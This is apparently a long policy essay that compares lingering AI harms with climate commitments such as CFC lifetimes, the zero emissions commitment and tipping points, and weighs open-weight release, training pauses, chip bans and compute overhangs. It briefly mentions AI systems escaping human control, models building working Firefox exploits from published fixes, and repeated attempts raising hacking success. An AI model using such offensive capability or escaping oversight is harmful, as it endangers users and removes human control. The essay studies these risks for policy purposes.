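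AISI's figures suggest that a buffer can last only months. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, comparable open-weight models would appear between August and November. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will match those jumps. Toner is not confident that buffers will always be long enough for people to adapt, especially if several new threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

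### The copies stay, but the advantage may not

Suppose a newly released model gives attackers an advantage A₀ over existing defences, and defenders halve whatever remains of it every eight months. After t months the advantage is

A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/8)

After two years there have been three halvings, so an eighth of the advantage remains, although every copy of the model may still exist.

This has the same form as the decay formula for CFCs, with the attackers' advantage in place of the amount of gas. The advantage has a lifetime of about 11.5 months, compared with about 52 years for CFC-11. If harm is proportional to the advantage, the total future harm equals what the attackers could do in 11.5 months if their advantage stayed at its initial level. Half of that harm comes in the first eight months.

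The eight months are invented, and there is little evidence for estimating the real figure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, few measures for making society more resilient to AI have been properly evaluated. Defences also help only when people install them, and publishing a security fix can help attackers until users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet shipped to users.

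The advantage can also grow. Toner points out that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking, whereas a CFC molecule never gets better at destroying ozone. The formula also covers only one model. If a developer releases a new one every eight months, each with an advantage of A₀ over the defences in place at its release, the attackers' advantage never falls below half of A₀.

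If defences don't improve at all, the whole advantage remains after two years, and after ten years the accumulated harm is about ten times the total in the first case. The released model would stay dangerous for longer than CFC-12 stays in the air. Pilz and colleagues worry about this in biotechnology, where even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A new vaccine or treatment might end the danger abruptly, but time alone would not reduce it.

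### The dispute over open release

People who oppose releasing the most capable models with open weights often begin by pointing out that a company can publish withheld weights later but can't take them back once they are out. This is a good reason to wait when nobody yet knows what a model can do. It doesn't settle how long to wait, and waiting has drawbacks.

Researchers and small companies can study and adapt an open-weight model without paying to train it, for example to make it work in a language that large companies neglect. People with sensitive data can run one without sending anything to a developer. AISI needs open weights for some of its safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that some models might enable serious misuse if their weights were open, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if their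 weights were closed.

Some users benefit when a released model can't be withdrawn. In June, people all over the world lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders, and a day after its release the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model of its own, as Lawfare reported. When a model runs on Rio's own computers, a foreign government can't switch it off, and neither can someone who later discovers that it is dangerous.

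The two sides also disagree about defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Papadatos, a critic of open release, replied in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, since a technology company with its own security team might halve the attackers' advantage in a few months, while a hospital with old equipment might take years.

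Supporters of open release often argue that a release should be judged by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. If a search engine or an older open model would help an attacker just as much, withholding the new weights achieves little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that in 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to act as capabilities grew. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June when it defended a hosted model by saying that other public models had the same vulnerabilities.

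Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single decision, but it can mislead over a series. If each release adds 5% to the existing risk, fifteen releases double it, even though nobody approved an increase of more than 5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation. The problem is worse when releases can't be revoked, because each one permanently joins the existing tools against which people judge the next. One remedy would be to compare each new model with the tools of some fixed year as well as with the latest ones.

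A developer also has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can give access to progressively larger groups before it releases the weights. It can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such filtering can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful knowledge.

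### Applying the four tests

Comparing a released model with a CFC requires a quantity that builds up or changes. The number of copies is the wrong one, because a single accessible copy can supply everyone. The advantage attackers still have over defences is more informative, though much harder to measure.

The release of a model cannot be reversed because copying the files is nearly free and many owners do not want to delete them. CFC chemistry does not help explain this.

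The time scale for a released AI model has to come from measurements, since it can't be derived from chemistry as a CFC's can, and none of this establishes a threshold. One measurement puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyberattacks. That lag would be wrong for future models if, for example, an open-weight model matched the best closed one on the day the closed one was released.

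The comparison is more useful for making decisions, mostly because of where it fails. Delaying the leak of a tonne of CFC-12 by eight months barely changes the damage it eventually does. In the example where defences improve, publishing the weights eight months later halves the total harm, provided that nobody else releases an equivalent model in the meantime. A short delay can therefore prevent much of the harm from a model whose main danger is hacking. If defences don't improve, the same delay only postpones the harm, and the developer would do better to remove the dangerous knowledge before release or keep the weights private. Even keeping them private may delay the harm by only about seven months, the time a rival needs to catch up, unless the rival keeps its weights private too.

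## Does warming continue after emissions stop?

CFCs keep destroying ozone for decades after they leak because they stay in the air. Some of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays there even longer, so it seems natural to conclude that the planet would keep warming long after people stopped burning coal and oil. NASA once gave this answer on its climate website, telling readers in 2007 to expect further warming "for at least several more decades, if not centuries" even if emissions stopped that day (quoted in Hausfather, 2021, *Will global warming ‘stop’ as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?*).

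The best current estimate is that the temperature would stay high but largely stop rising once carbon dioxide emissions reached zero. The older view that warming would continue came from experiments that tested a different scenario.

### Holding the air constant

In 2005 Wigley and, separately, Meehl and colleagues calculated that the planet would keep warming even if the amounts of greenhouse gases and aerosols (fine particles, many of which reflect sunlight) in the air stayed fixed. In a set of similar experiments in the IPCC's 2007 report, researchers held the air at its composition in 2000, and the simulated planet warmed by about another 0.5 °C over 100 years. This further warming is called the constant-composition commitment, and many people took it to be unavoidable.

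Matthews (2023), in *How much additional global warming should we expect from past CO2 emissions?*, traces the confusion partly to the design of early climate models. These models didn't include the carbon cycle, the exchange of carbon between air, sea, plants and soil. Researchers had to enter the amount of carbon dioxide in the air themselves, and the model calculated the temperature. Such a model couldn't show what would happen if emissions stopped, because it couldn't calculate how much carbon dioxide would remain in the air.

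Keeping the amount of carbon dioxide in the air constant requires continued emissions, because the land and the ocean keep removing it. Hausfather estimates that this would take around 30% of today's emissions, though the share would shrink over time.

MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues point out in *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (2020) that the extra warming in the constant-composition experiments comes mainly from the future emissions needed to hold concentrations constant. In a 2010 comparison, Matthews and Weaver found about 0.3 °C of further warming by 2200 with constant concentrations and almost none with zero emissions.

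### Two effects that nearly cancel

When emissions stop, the Earth's surface is still cooler than the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually make it, because the ocean is absorbing heat. The ocean has stored roughly 91% of the extra heat the Earth has retained since 1971, according to *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (Palazzo Corner, Siegert and colleagues, 2023). As the deeper water warms, it takes up less heat, so more heat stays at the surface and warms it.

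Once emissions stop, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air also begins to fall. Seawater keeps dissolving it, and plants and soils keep storing it, quickly at first and then more slowly. The air then traps less heat, which cools the surface.

MacDougall and colleagues put both effects into one equation for the zero emissions commitment (ZEC). Slightly rearranged, it is

λ × ZEC = ε(N₀ − N) − F_ocean − F_land

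Here N₀ is the rate at which the planet, mostly the ocean, was taking up heat when emissions stopped, and N is the rate at some later date. F_ocean and F_land are the reductions in heat-trapping as carbon moves from the air into the ocean and the land. All four are in watts per square metre. The factor ε adjusts for where the ocean takes up heat, since uptake near the poles cools the air more than uptake in the tropics. Dividing by λ, the extra heat that the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming, converts the result to a temperature.

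In *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (2026), Sanderson and colleagues fitted a simple model to ten larger ones to estimate the size of each effect. After 50 years, the ocean's delayed warming adds roughly 0.2 °C, and the fall in carbon dioxide cools the planet by almost exactly as much. Because the two effects nearly cancel, a modest error in either estimate can change whether the planet is predicted to warm or cool. If the ocean's contribution were 0.3 °C, for example, the planet would warm by a further 0.1 °C.

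Hausfather attributes the cancellation to chance. The same mixing of the upper ocean carries both heat and carbon down from the surface, but MacDougall and colleagues found that in the first few decades the ocean generally takes up too little carbon to offset the warming. Plants and soils have to make up the difference, and estimates of how much carbon they will store vary widely between models. In the 2026 decomposition, however, the ten models differed more than twice as much over the ocean's delayed warming as over the carbon, which suggests that the delayed warming is the main source of uncertainty.

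Temperature stays high for centuries because carbon dioxide doesn't fall all the way back to its earlier level. Palazzo Corner and colleagues cite simulations in which 100 billion tonnes of carbon are emitted. After 1,000 years, 59% of that carbon is in the ocean, 16% is on land and 25% is still in the air.

### What the models simulate

MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 models. Nine were full Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, the ocean and the carbon cycle in detail, and nine were simpler models that run fast enough to simulate a thousand years. In the main experiment, carbon dioxide in the air rose by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level until total emissions reached 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, enough for about 2 °C of warming. Emissions then dropped to zero at once. Other gases, aerosols and land use stayed at pre-industrial levels, so the experiment measured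 the effect of carbon dioxide alone.

Fifty years after emissions stopped, the temperature had changed by an average of −0.07 °C, with a range from −0.36 to +0.29 °C. Atmospheric carbon dioxide had fallen in every model, by 52 to 91 parts per million. Some models were still warming, while others had cooled noticeably.

Even a tenth of a degree matters to governments with a temperature target, because it corresponds to about six years of emissions. The IPCC's best estimate is that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon cause about 1.65 °C of warming, so 0.1 °C corresponds to about 60 billion tonnes. The world emits about 10 billion tonnes a year.

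Emissions won't stop overnight, so researchers also ran nine of the models with a smoother path, in which emissions rose and fell over a century. The temperature ended up very close to where it did when emissions stopped abruptly. With a gradual decline, though, part of the delayed warming or cooling happens before emissions reach zero.

Newer estimates of the average are slightly lower. Williams, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A normalised framework for the Zero Emissions Commitment*, report a mean of −0.11 °C for nine Earth system models, with a range from −0.3 to +0.28 °C. They used simulations from the same project as MacDougall and colleagues, so their result doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. Borowiak, King and colleagues (2025), in *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions*, filtered out natural temperature variations and found a median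 of −0.19 °C, with a range from −0.44 to +0.04 °C.

The design of the experiment also affects the answer. In experiments where carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, emissions keep growing and are far above present levels just before they stop. In *flat10MIP*, Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025) instead held emissions at 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century, which is closer to what people emit now. Over the 50 years after emissions stopped, the warming or cooling was on average 30% smaller than in the 1% experiments.

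A "roughly flat" temperature can still take decades or centuries to stabilise. In the simulations analysed in *Climate Stabilisation Under Net Zero CO2 Emissions*, the median global temperature took about 90 years to become stable, and individual models took between 64 and 330 years.

### Why further warming remains possible

Palazzo Corner and colleagues accept zero further warming as the best estimate but object to treating it as certain. The IPCC gave a more than 66% chance that the temperature change after 50 years would be smaller than 0.3 °C in either direction. If the remaining third divides evenly between warming and cooling, the chance of at least 0.3 °C of further warming is about one in six. This matches the odds in Dunning's *Emissions plans must consider risk of global warming continuing after net zero*, an Imperial College London account of their work. A world that reached zero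 emissions at 2 °C of warming could end up above 2.3 °C.

Researchers have identified 26 processes that could affect temperatures after emissions stop, more than half of which could cause significant warming. Thawing permafrost, for example, releases carbon over a century or more, but few of the models in the comparison include it. Other missing processes could reduce warming. Forests spreading north might absorb about as much carbon as the permafrost loses, though there is little evidence for this.

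Fifty years may also be too short to test whether warming continues. MacDougall and colleagues describe a 2015 simulation by Frölicher and Paynter in which emissions stopped at 2 °C of warming. The planet cooled for some decades, then began to warm again, and after 1,000 years it was 0.5 °C warmer than when emissions stopped. This result is unusual, since most of the models that MacDougall and colleagues ran for longer than 150 years cooled in the long term, but it is hard to dismiss because it comes from a full Earth system model.

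Temperature change after emissions stop may also depend on how much people have already emitted. When total emissions were 2,000 billion tonnes instead of 1,000 billion, the range of temperature change 50 years after emissions stopped widened to between −0.40 and +0.52 °C, and the average rose to +0.10 °C. Delay therefore makes the planet hotter when emissions stop and may also increase the warming that follows.

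### Carbon dioxide alone, or everything

All of these figures are for carbon dioxide alone. People also emit methane and other greenhouse gases, which warm the planet, and aerosols, most of which cool it. In 2018 the IPCC used a simple model to compare different meanings of "zero emissions", and Hausfather reports the results.

| Emissions that stop | Temperature by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Roughly flat |
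| Carbon dioxide and aerosols | About 0.4 °C warmer than if only carbon dioxide stops |
| All greenhouse gases | About 0.5 °C cooler than if only carbon dioxide stops |
| All greenhouse gases and aerosols | Rises for about 20 years, then falls, for about 0.2 °C of cooling overall |

The results differ because the substances stay in the air for different lengths of time. Aerosols soon fall out, which ends their cooling effect. Methane has an atmospheric lifetime of about 12 years, so less than 2% of it would remain after 50 years. If people stop emitting both, the loss of aerosols first warms the planet, and the loss of methane then cools it by a larger amount.

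"Net zero" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit, or that removals balance emissions of all greenhouse gases. The second standard is stricter because farms will probably go on emitting some methane, and to balance it people would have to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit.

*Multi-century cooling after net-zero greenhouse gas emissions*, published in July 2026, considers this stricter standard. Nathaniel Tarshish and his co-authors estimate that meeting it this century would lower the global temperature by at least 0.6 °C over the following centuries, according to the Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026). An earlier conference abstract, *Cooling after net zero* (Tarshish, Jeevanjee and Fung, 2025), gave a median estimate that 40% of the warming would disappear, with more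 than 95% confidence in at least some decline.

This result doesn't refute Palazzo Corner and colleagues, whose one-in-six risk concerns carbon dioxide alone. It also assumes that people keep emissions and removals in balance for centuries.

### Temperature levels off, but the sea keeps rising

Ice sheets and glaciers keep losing ice after the air has stopped warming, just as a block of ice on a kitchen table keeps melting in a room that stays at 20°C. The deep ocean also keeps expanding as heat slowly reaches it.

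Palazzo Corner and colleagues estimate the total sea-level rise for each degree of surface warming at about 0.6 metres after 100 years, 4 metres after 2,000 years and 7 metres after 10,000 years. If the rise stays proportional to the warming, a world that levels off at 2 °C would see about 1.2, 8 and 14 metres over the same periods. After emissions stop, that world would therefore warm very little further, but its seas would still rise by several metres.

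The slow cooling that Tarshish and colleagues project wouldn't prevent this. The Salata Institute notes that seas would continue to rise as the ocean took up heat, even while the surface cooled. Hausfather suggests that people may have to lower the temperature to halt the rise, by removing more carbon dioxide than they emit.

### Emissions from machines that already exist

Existing equipment creates a different kind of commitment. A power station that opened last year will probably run for decades, and its owners would lose money by closing it early. In 2010 Davis and colleagues estimated future emissions from the power stations, vehicles and other equipment already in use, and Tong and colleagues made a new estimate in 2019.

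The basic calculation multiplies each machine's yearly emissions by the years it has left, then adds up the results. For example, a power station that emits 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has 30 years left contributes 120 million tonnes. If the owners close it after ten years, it emits 40 million tonnes and the other 80 million never reach the air.

Tong and colleagues concluded that existing energy infrastructure jeopardized the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. In the same year, Smith and colleagues concluded that it did not yet commit the world to 1.5 °C. In 2022, Trout and colleagues found that burning the fuel from existing extraction projects would warm the world by more than 1.5 °C. Such estimates depend on how long people are likely to keep using the equipment, and they grow as people build more.

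Matthews argues that future warming is hard to avoid more because of this inertia in technology and politics than because of inertia in the climate. Governments can reduce this inertia by paying or requiring owners to close plants early. These emissions are therefore expensive to avoid but not physically inevitable.

### Counting the options that remain

*Lost options commitment* (Martínez Montero, Brede and colleagues, 2023) measures how much present policy narrows the choices of later generations. Most other estimates of commitment measure a future harm, such as degrees of warming or metres of sea level rise.

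Their method needs a target, a time limit and a list of things people might do. In their example, the target is to keep sea-level rise below 3 metres for 2,000 years. The list combines three kinds of action:

- People cut emissions slowly, at a medium rate or fast. Starting from 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, these rates would take about 125, 40 or 13 years to reach zero.
- They remove no carbon from the air, or 1 or 2 billion tonnes a year.
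- They either leave sunlight alone or spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. The spraying can be weak or strong, and can end when emissions reach zero or last for the full 2,000 years. With no spraying, this makes five choices.

Multiplying 3 by 3 by 5 gives 45 options. The researchers take the state of the climate in a given year, along with that year's emissions, and use a simple climate model to simulate each option for 2,000 years. An option is lost if the sea rises more than 3 metres at any time. The commitment level is the percentage of options lost:

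commitment level = 100 × (options lost ÷ 45)

They repeated this for every tenth year from 2020 to 2100 along several standard emission scenarios. In a middle scenario, three of the 45 options, or about 7%, had already failed in 2020. All three combined slow emission cuts and no carbon removal with either no spraying or spraying that ended when emissions reached zero. By 2030 the same combinations also failed with medium cuts, and by 2050 with fast cuts, which brings the total to at least nine, or 20%. Most options were still open in 2050, but each of them required removing carbon from the air or continuing to spray for 2,000 years.

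In the highest-emission scenario, people had lost more than half the options by 2050. The result depended on more than temperature. Two years from different scenarios could have similar temperatures but different commitment levels, partly because emission rates differed.

A lost option can become available again. In the lowest-emission scenario, people begin removing carbon dioxide around 2075, and by 2090 all 45 options meet the target.

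The percentage depends on the limits chosen. A lower limit on sea-level rise makes more options fail, as does a longer time limit, up to about 2,500 years. Martínez Montero and colleagues varied both limits and found that small changes usually made little difference.

The list of options raises a harder problem, because every option counts equally, however costly or unlikely. Eighteen of the 45 require someone to keep spraying particles for 2,000 years, longer than almost any institution has lasted. Removing those eighteen leaves 27 options, of which at least nine have failed by 2050 in the middle scenario. The commitment level therefore rises from at least 20% to at least 33%, although nothing about the climate has changed.

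## What would still be on its way if AI development stopped?

How much warming is still to come depends on whether people hold the atmosphere's composition constant or stop emitting carbon dioxide altogether. People who say that harm from AI is already on its way often don't specify which kind of stop they mean.

"Stopping AI development" could mean that companies train no new large models, release no new models or install no new chips. It could also mean that everyone switches off existing models. Someone who predicts a wave of AI-assisted fraud "even if development stopped tomorrow" could be right under any of the first three meanings but wrong if existing models were switched off.

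### No new large training runs

Developers make a model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. In *post-training*, the developer trains it further, for example by rewarding it for completing tasks. A ban on large pretraining runs would still allow post-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing models into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. They have no measurement to support this judgement, but it suggests how much progress such a ban might still allow.

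People can also get more out of a finished model without training it at all. They can give it tools, such as a web browser or a program that tests its code, or they can let it try more often. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt at a hack, its chance of succeeding at least once is 67% in five attempts and 99% in twenty. The attacker needs more computing power, but not a better model. Repetition works well for hacking because attackers can see whether they got in. It works less well where nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and not at all on tasks the model never solves.

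A ban on large training runs would free many chips for this kind of use. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. At that ratio, the chips from one training run could run 1,250 copies at once.

More customers could use the models too. If one hospital in ten uses a model, its use could grow roughly tenfold without any further training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) argues that companies should move computing from research to customers and safety work. In its illustrative example, a company cuts the share of computing it uses to make models more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Slowing research in this way could speed up adoption.

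Researchers would keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Pilz and colleagues used image-recognition figures in which the computing needed for a given result halved about every nine months. If language models improved at that rate, then after 18 months a training run just under a legal size limit would achieve what had required a run four times the limit.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limiting the result of pretraining instead. Developers would agree not to go below a certain *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that companies could cheat. For example, a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z.

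This first stop resembles the constant-composition experiments, in which continuing emissions caused most of the further warming. People would stop making more powerful models but keep running existing ones, and this continued use would cause much of the later harm.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A small version of this stop began in November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

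According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic kept its existing models available and continued smaller-scale research during the delay. Amodei expected this research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety and security.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated with its own model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

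The figure is so small mainly because the forecasters assume research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and look for training methods, so they can start the January run with better ones than they had in November. Two or three days is about 6% of six weeks, so the other 94% makes no difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Moving 100 people away from that research might add to the delay. Nobody can check the estimate directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened if training had started on time.

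Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival and still barely change when the first dangerous system appears. The delay could also be worthwhile because it would give Anthropic six more weeks to improve its security before it has new weights to protect.

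A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would now use its chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. If so, it gave up less than six weeks. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a sham.

### No new releases

If companies stopped releasing models but kept training them, the public would go on using the old ones while developers used better ones privately. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower progress in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to steal or to *distil* (use to generate training data for their own). A ban on releases would make distillation harder, but thieves could still take the unreleased weights.

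The developers themselves could use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes that they wait 60 to 90 days before doing so with a significantly more capable model, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

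In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

A repeated two-week wait therefore has a much larger modelled effect than a single six-week delay to pretraining. In the model, AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, so holding back each new AI model slows work on the next. The delay is limited, though, because researchers can continue with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

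### No new chips

A ban on new chips could cover deliveries or only new orders. Even if deliveries stopped, companies could enlarge their training runs for a while by taking chips from other work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* considers a milder case, in which the supply of computing grows more slowly. It estimates that leading companies could still increase training computing fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their total computing.

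The arithmetic for a complete stop is similar. A company that uses 10% of its computing for its largest training run can make that run at most ten times larger. If the run grows fivefold a year, it reaches that limit after about 17 months, and further progress then has to come from better methods. Those methods might also increase the pressure to lift the ban. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that greater efficiency makes companies want to spend more on computing.

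If the ban covered only new orders, many chips could still arrive. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count described in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounted for more than $1 trillion of this, and its commitments had grown nearly eightfold in a year.

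The total is a poor guide to how much computing is on its way. About $1.3 trillion of it is for future leases, some lasting 30 years. A 30-year lease at $1 billion a year would add as much to the total as $30 billion of chips due next spring, but the chips would provide far more computing for AI in 2027. The total also includes energy and items unrelated to data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon, and each company reports its figures differently.

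The companies could also cancel some of these contracts, probably at a high price. Stanciuc cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off, in which case some companies might want to cancel. The $3 trillion therefore resembles the future emissions of existing power stations, which depend on how long the owners keep them running.

### Would progress catch up after a pause?

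A pause can leave developers with unused resources, known as an *overhang*. Larsen and colleagues argue that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. A limit on pretraining leaves better methods unused. Moving a company's chips from research to serving customers creates a *compute overhang*, because the company can later move them back. A waiting period leaves finished models that staff aren't yet allowed to use for research.

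Critics of a pause fear that developers would use everything they had saved up as soon as it ended. Capabilities would then jump, leaving people little time to study one generation of models before the next arrived.

How much of a pause lasts depends on how much lost progress developers recover. If a pause takes T months and they recover a share r of the lost progress, then

lasting delay = (1 − r) × T

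A two-year pause delays AI by two years if r is 0, and causes no lasting delay if r is 1, because developers catch up completely. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that r is about 0.94 for Anthropic's six weeks. That value shouldn't be applied to a longer or stricter pause, because so much other research continued during those weeks.

AI Impacts expects the true value to lie between the extremes but doesn't know where. Full recovery is unlikely because developers learn from each training run. A very large run would probably go better if the company had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A pause also interrupts the income and investment that new models bring in, and leaves researchers without AI tools that would have sped up their work.

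A jump also happens only if the pause ends suddenly or developers find a way around it. The pause could end suddenly if a court struck down the law or a government panicked about a foreign rival. If regulators raised the limit gradually, developers couldn't use all their spare chips at once. AI Impacts calls the usual argument that slowing AI is unsafe because it causes faster progress later "far too strong". The argument doesn't apply to policies that make chips more expensive or slow the spread of ideas, since these don't leave developers with a stock of idle chips.

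A reader's comment on *Cruxes for overhang* suggested a further risk, that a pause could leave capabilities higher than if it had never happened. Companies short of chips might work harder on efficiency, and some of their new methods might work even better once chips were plentiful again. The original author was sceptical, because companies already have good reason to look for efficient methods when they have plenty of chips.

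Even a large jump wouldn't necessarily make a pause harmful. Suppose developers stop for two years, then make two years' progress in six months. Dangerous models arrive later, but people have only a quarter of the usual time to study each generation. AI Impacts considers time most valuable just before dangerous models arrive, when researchers can study models that closely resemble them. Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang is bad on balance only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

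Much then depends on how people use that time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress, by about a year. They doubt a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to establish longer-lasting controls, which could stop companies from moving the chips straight back to research.

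### Switching off existing models

If people stopped using existing models altogether, most of these effects would end. A data centre needs electricity, repairs and someone to pay for them, whereas the ocean goes on absorbing heat without human action. The owner can also close a data centre early, as with a power station.

A company can quickly switch off a model it hosts, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model would have to stop using it themselves. Businesses would also lose AI tools that their work depends on. These obstacles could keep models running for a long time, but the harm would still depend on people's decisions.

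People disagree about which decisions are realistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Lifland wants American developers to pause research as soon as possible while their government tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. A forecast that AI harm is unavoidable therefore includes a forecast about politics.

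Published methods are a harder case because they persist without anyone running a machine. If a researcher publishes a cheaper way to train a model, no government can make everyone forget it. Secret methods can also leak, as Larsen and colleagues warn. But a method does nothing until someone uses it, so it is more like coal in the ground than carbon dioxide in the air, except that it doesn't run out with use. Governments can still restrict the chips needed to apply it, although this becomes less effective as better methods need fewer chips.

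The closest match to ocean heat is the continuing harm from something an AI model has already produced. For example, if every copy of GLM-5.3 were switched off, the attacks it built against Firefox would still work until users installed the update. If someone had already used one of those attacks to steal and publish a person's medical records, neither the update nor the end of AI development would make the records private again.

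## When is a climate threshold a point of no return?

Past a certain amount of warming, even cooling the planet slightly might not save Greenland's ice. By contrast, if people switched off every AI model, most of the harm those models could still do would end.

A slow system can cross a tipping point centuries before it reaches the point of no return. Crossing the threshold starts a change that people may still be able to stop if they bring the temperature back down soon enough.

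### What counts as a tipping element

In a 2008 paper, Timothy Lenton and colleagues defined a tipping point as a threshold at which a very small extra push makes a fundamental difference to a system's condition or later course. They defined a tipping element as a part of the climate system, roughly 1,000 kilometres across or larger, that people's actions this century could push past such a threshold. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) builds on their definition of a tipping point.

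*Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk, 2025) defines a tipping element more formally. The definition combines everything that pushes on the system into one control, ρ, usually global warming since pre-industrial times. It also uses a feature that shows the system's condition, such as the volume of an ice sheet. The system is a tipping element if there is a critical value of ρ beyond which any further increase qualitatively changes that feature.

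The 2008 list had nine elements. The 2022 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues has sixteen: nine that affect the climate of the whole planet and seven that matter mainly for particular regions. The review dropped Arctic summer sea ice, although the ice has an amplifying feedback: it reflects sunlight, so losing some of it warms the sea and melts more. The ice has declined roughly in proportion to total emissions, and the feedback seems too weak to keep the loss going if warming stopped.

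Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, published in 2026, describe the strength of a feedback by its *loop gain*, g:

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

Here Δx is the change in one round of the feedback. If each tonne of melted ice causes another half tonne to melt, g is 0.5, and the first tonne leads to a total loss of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 tonnes, as the feedback dies out. If g is greater than 1, each round is larger than the one before, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a squeal. A system needs a feedback with g greater than 1 to have a tipping point.

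### A model with two resting states

A short equation reproduces the main behaviour:

dx/dt = x − x³ + μ

Here x is the state of the system, with −1 for an intact ice sheet and +1 for a lost one, μ is the outside push, such as global warming, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The term x is the amplifying feedback, since it pushes the system further in whichever direction it has moved from zero. The term −x³ is the stabilising feedback, which is weak near zero but strengthens quickly as x moves away from it.

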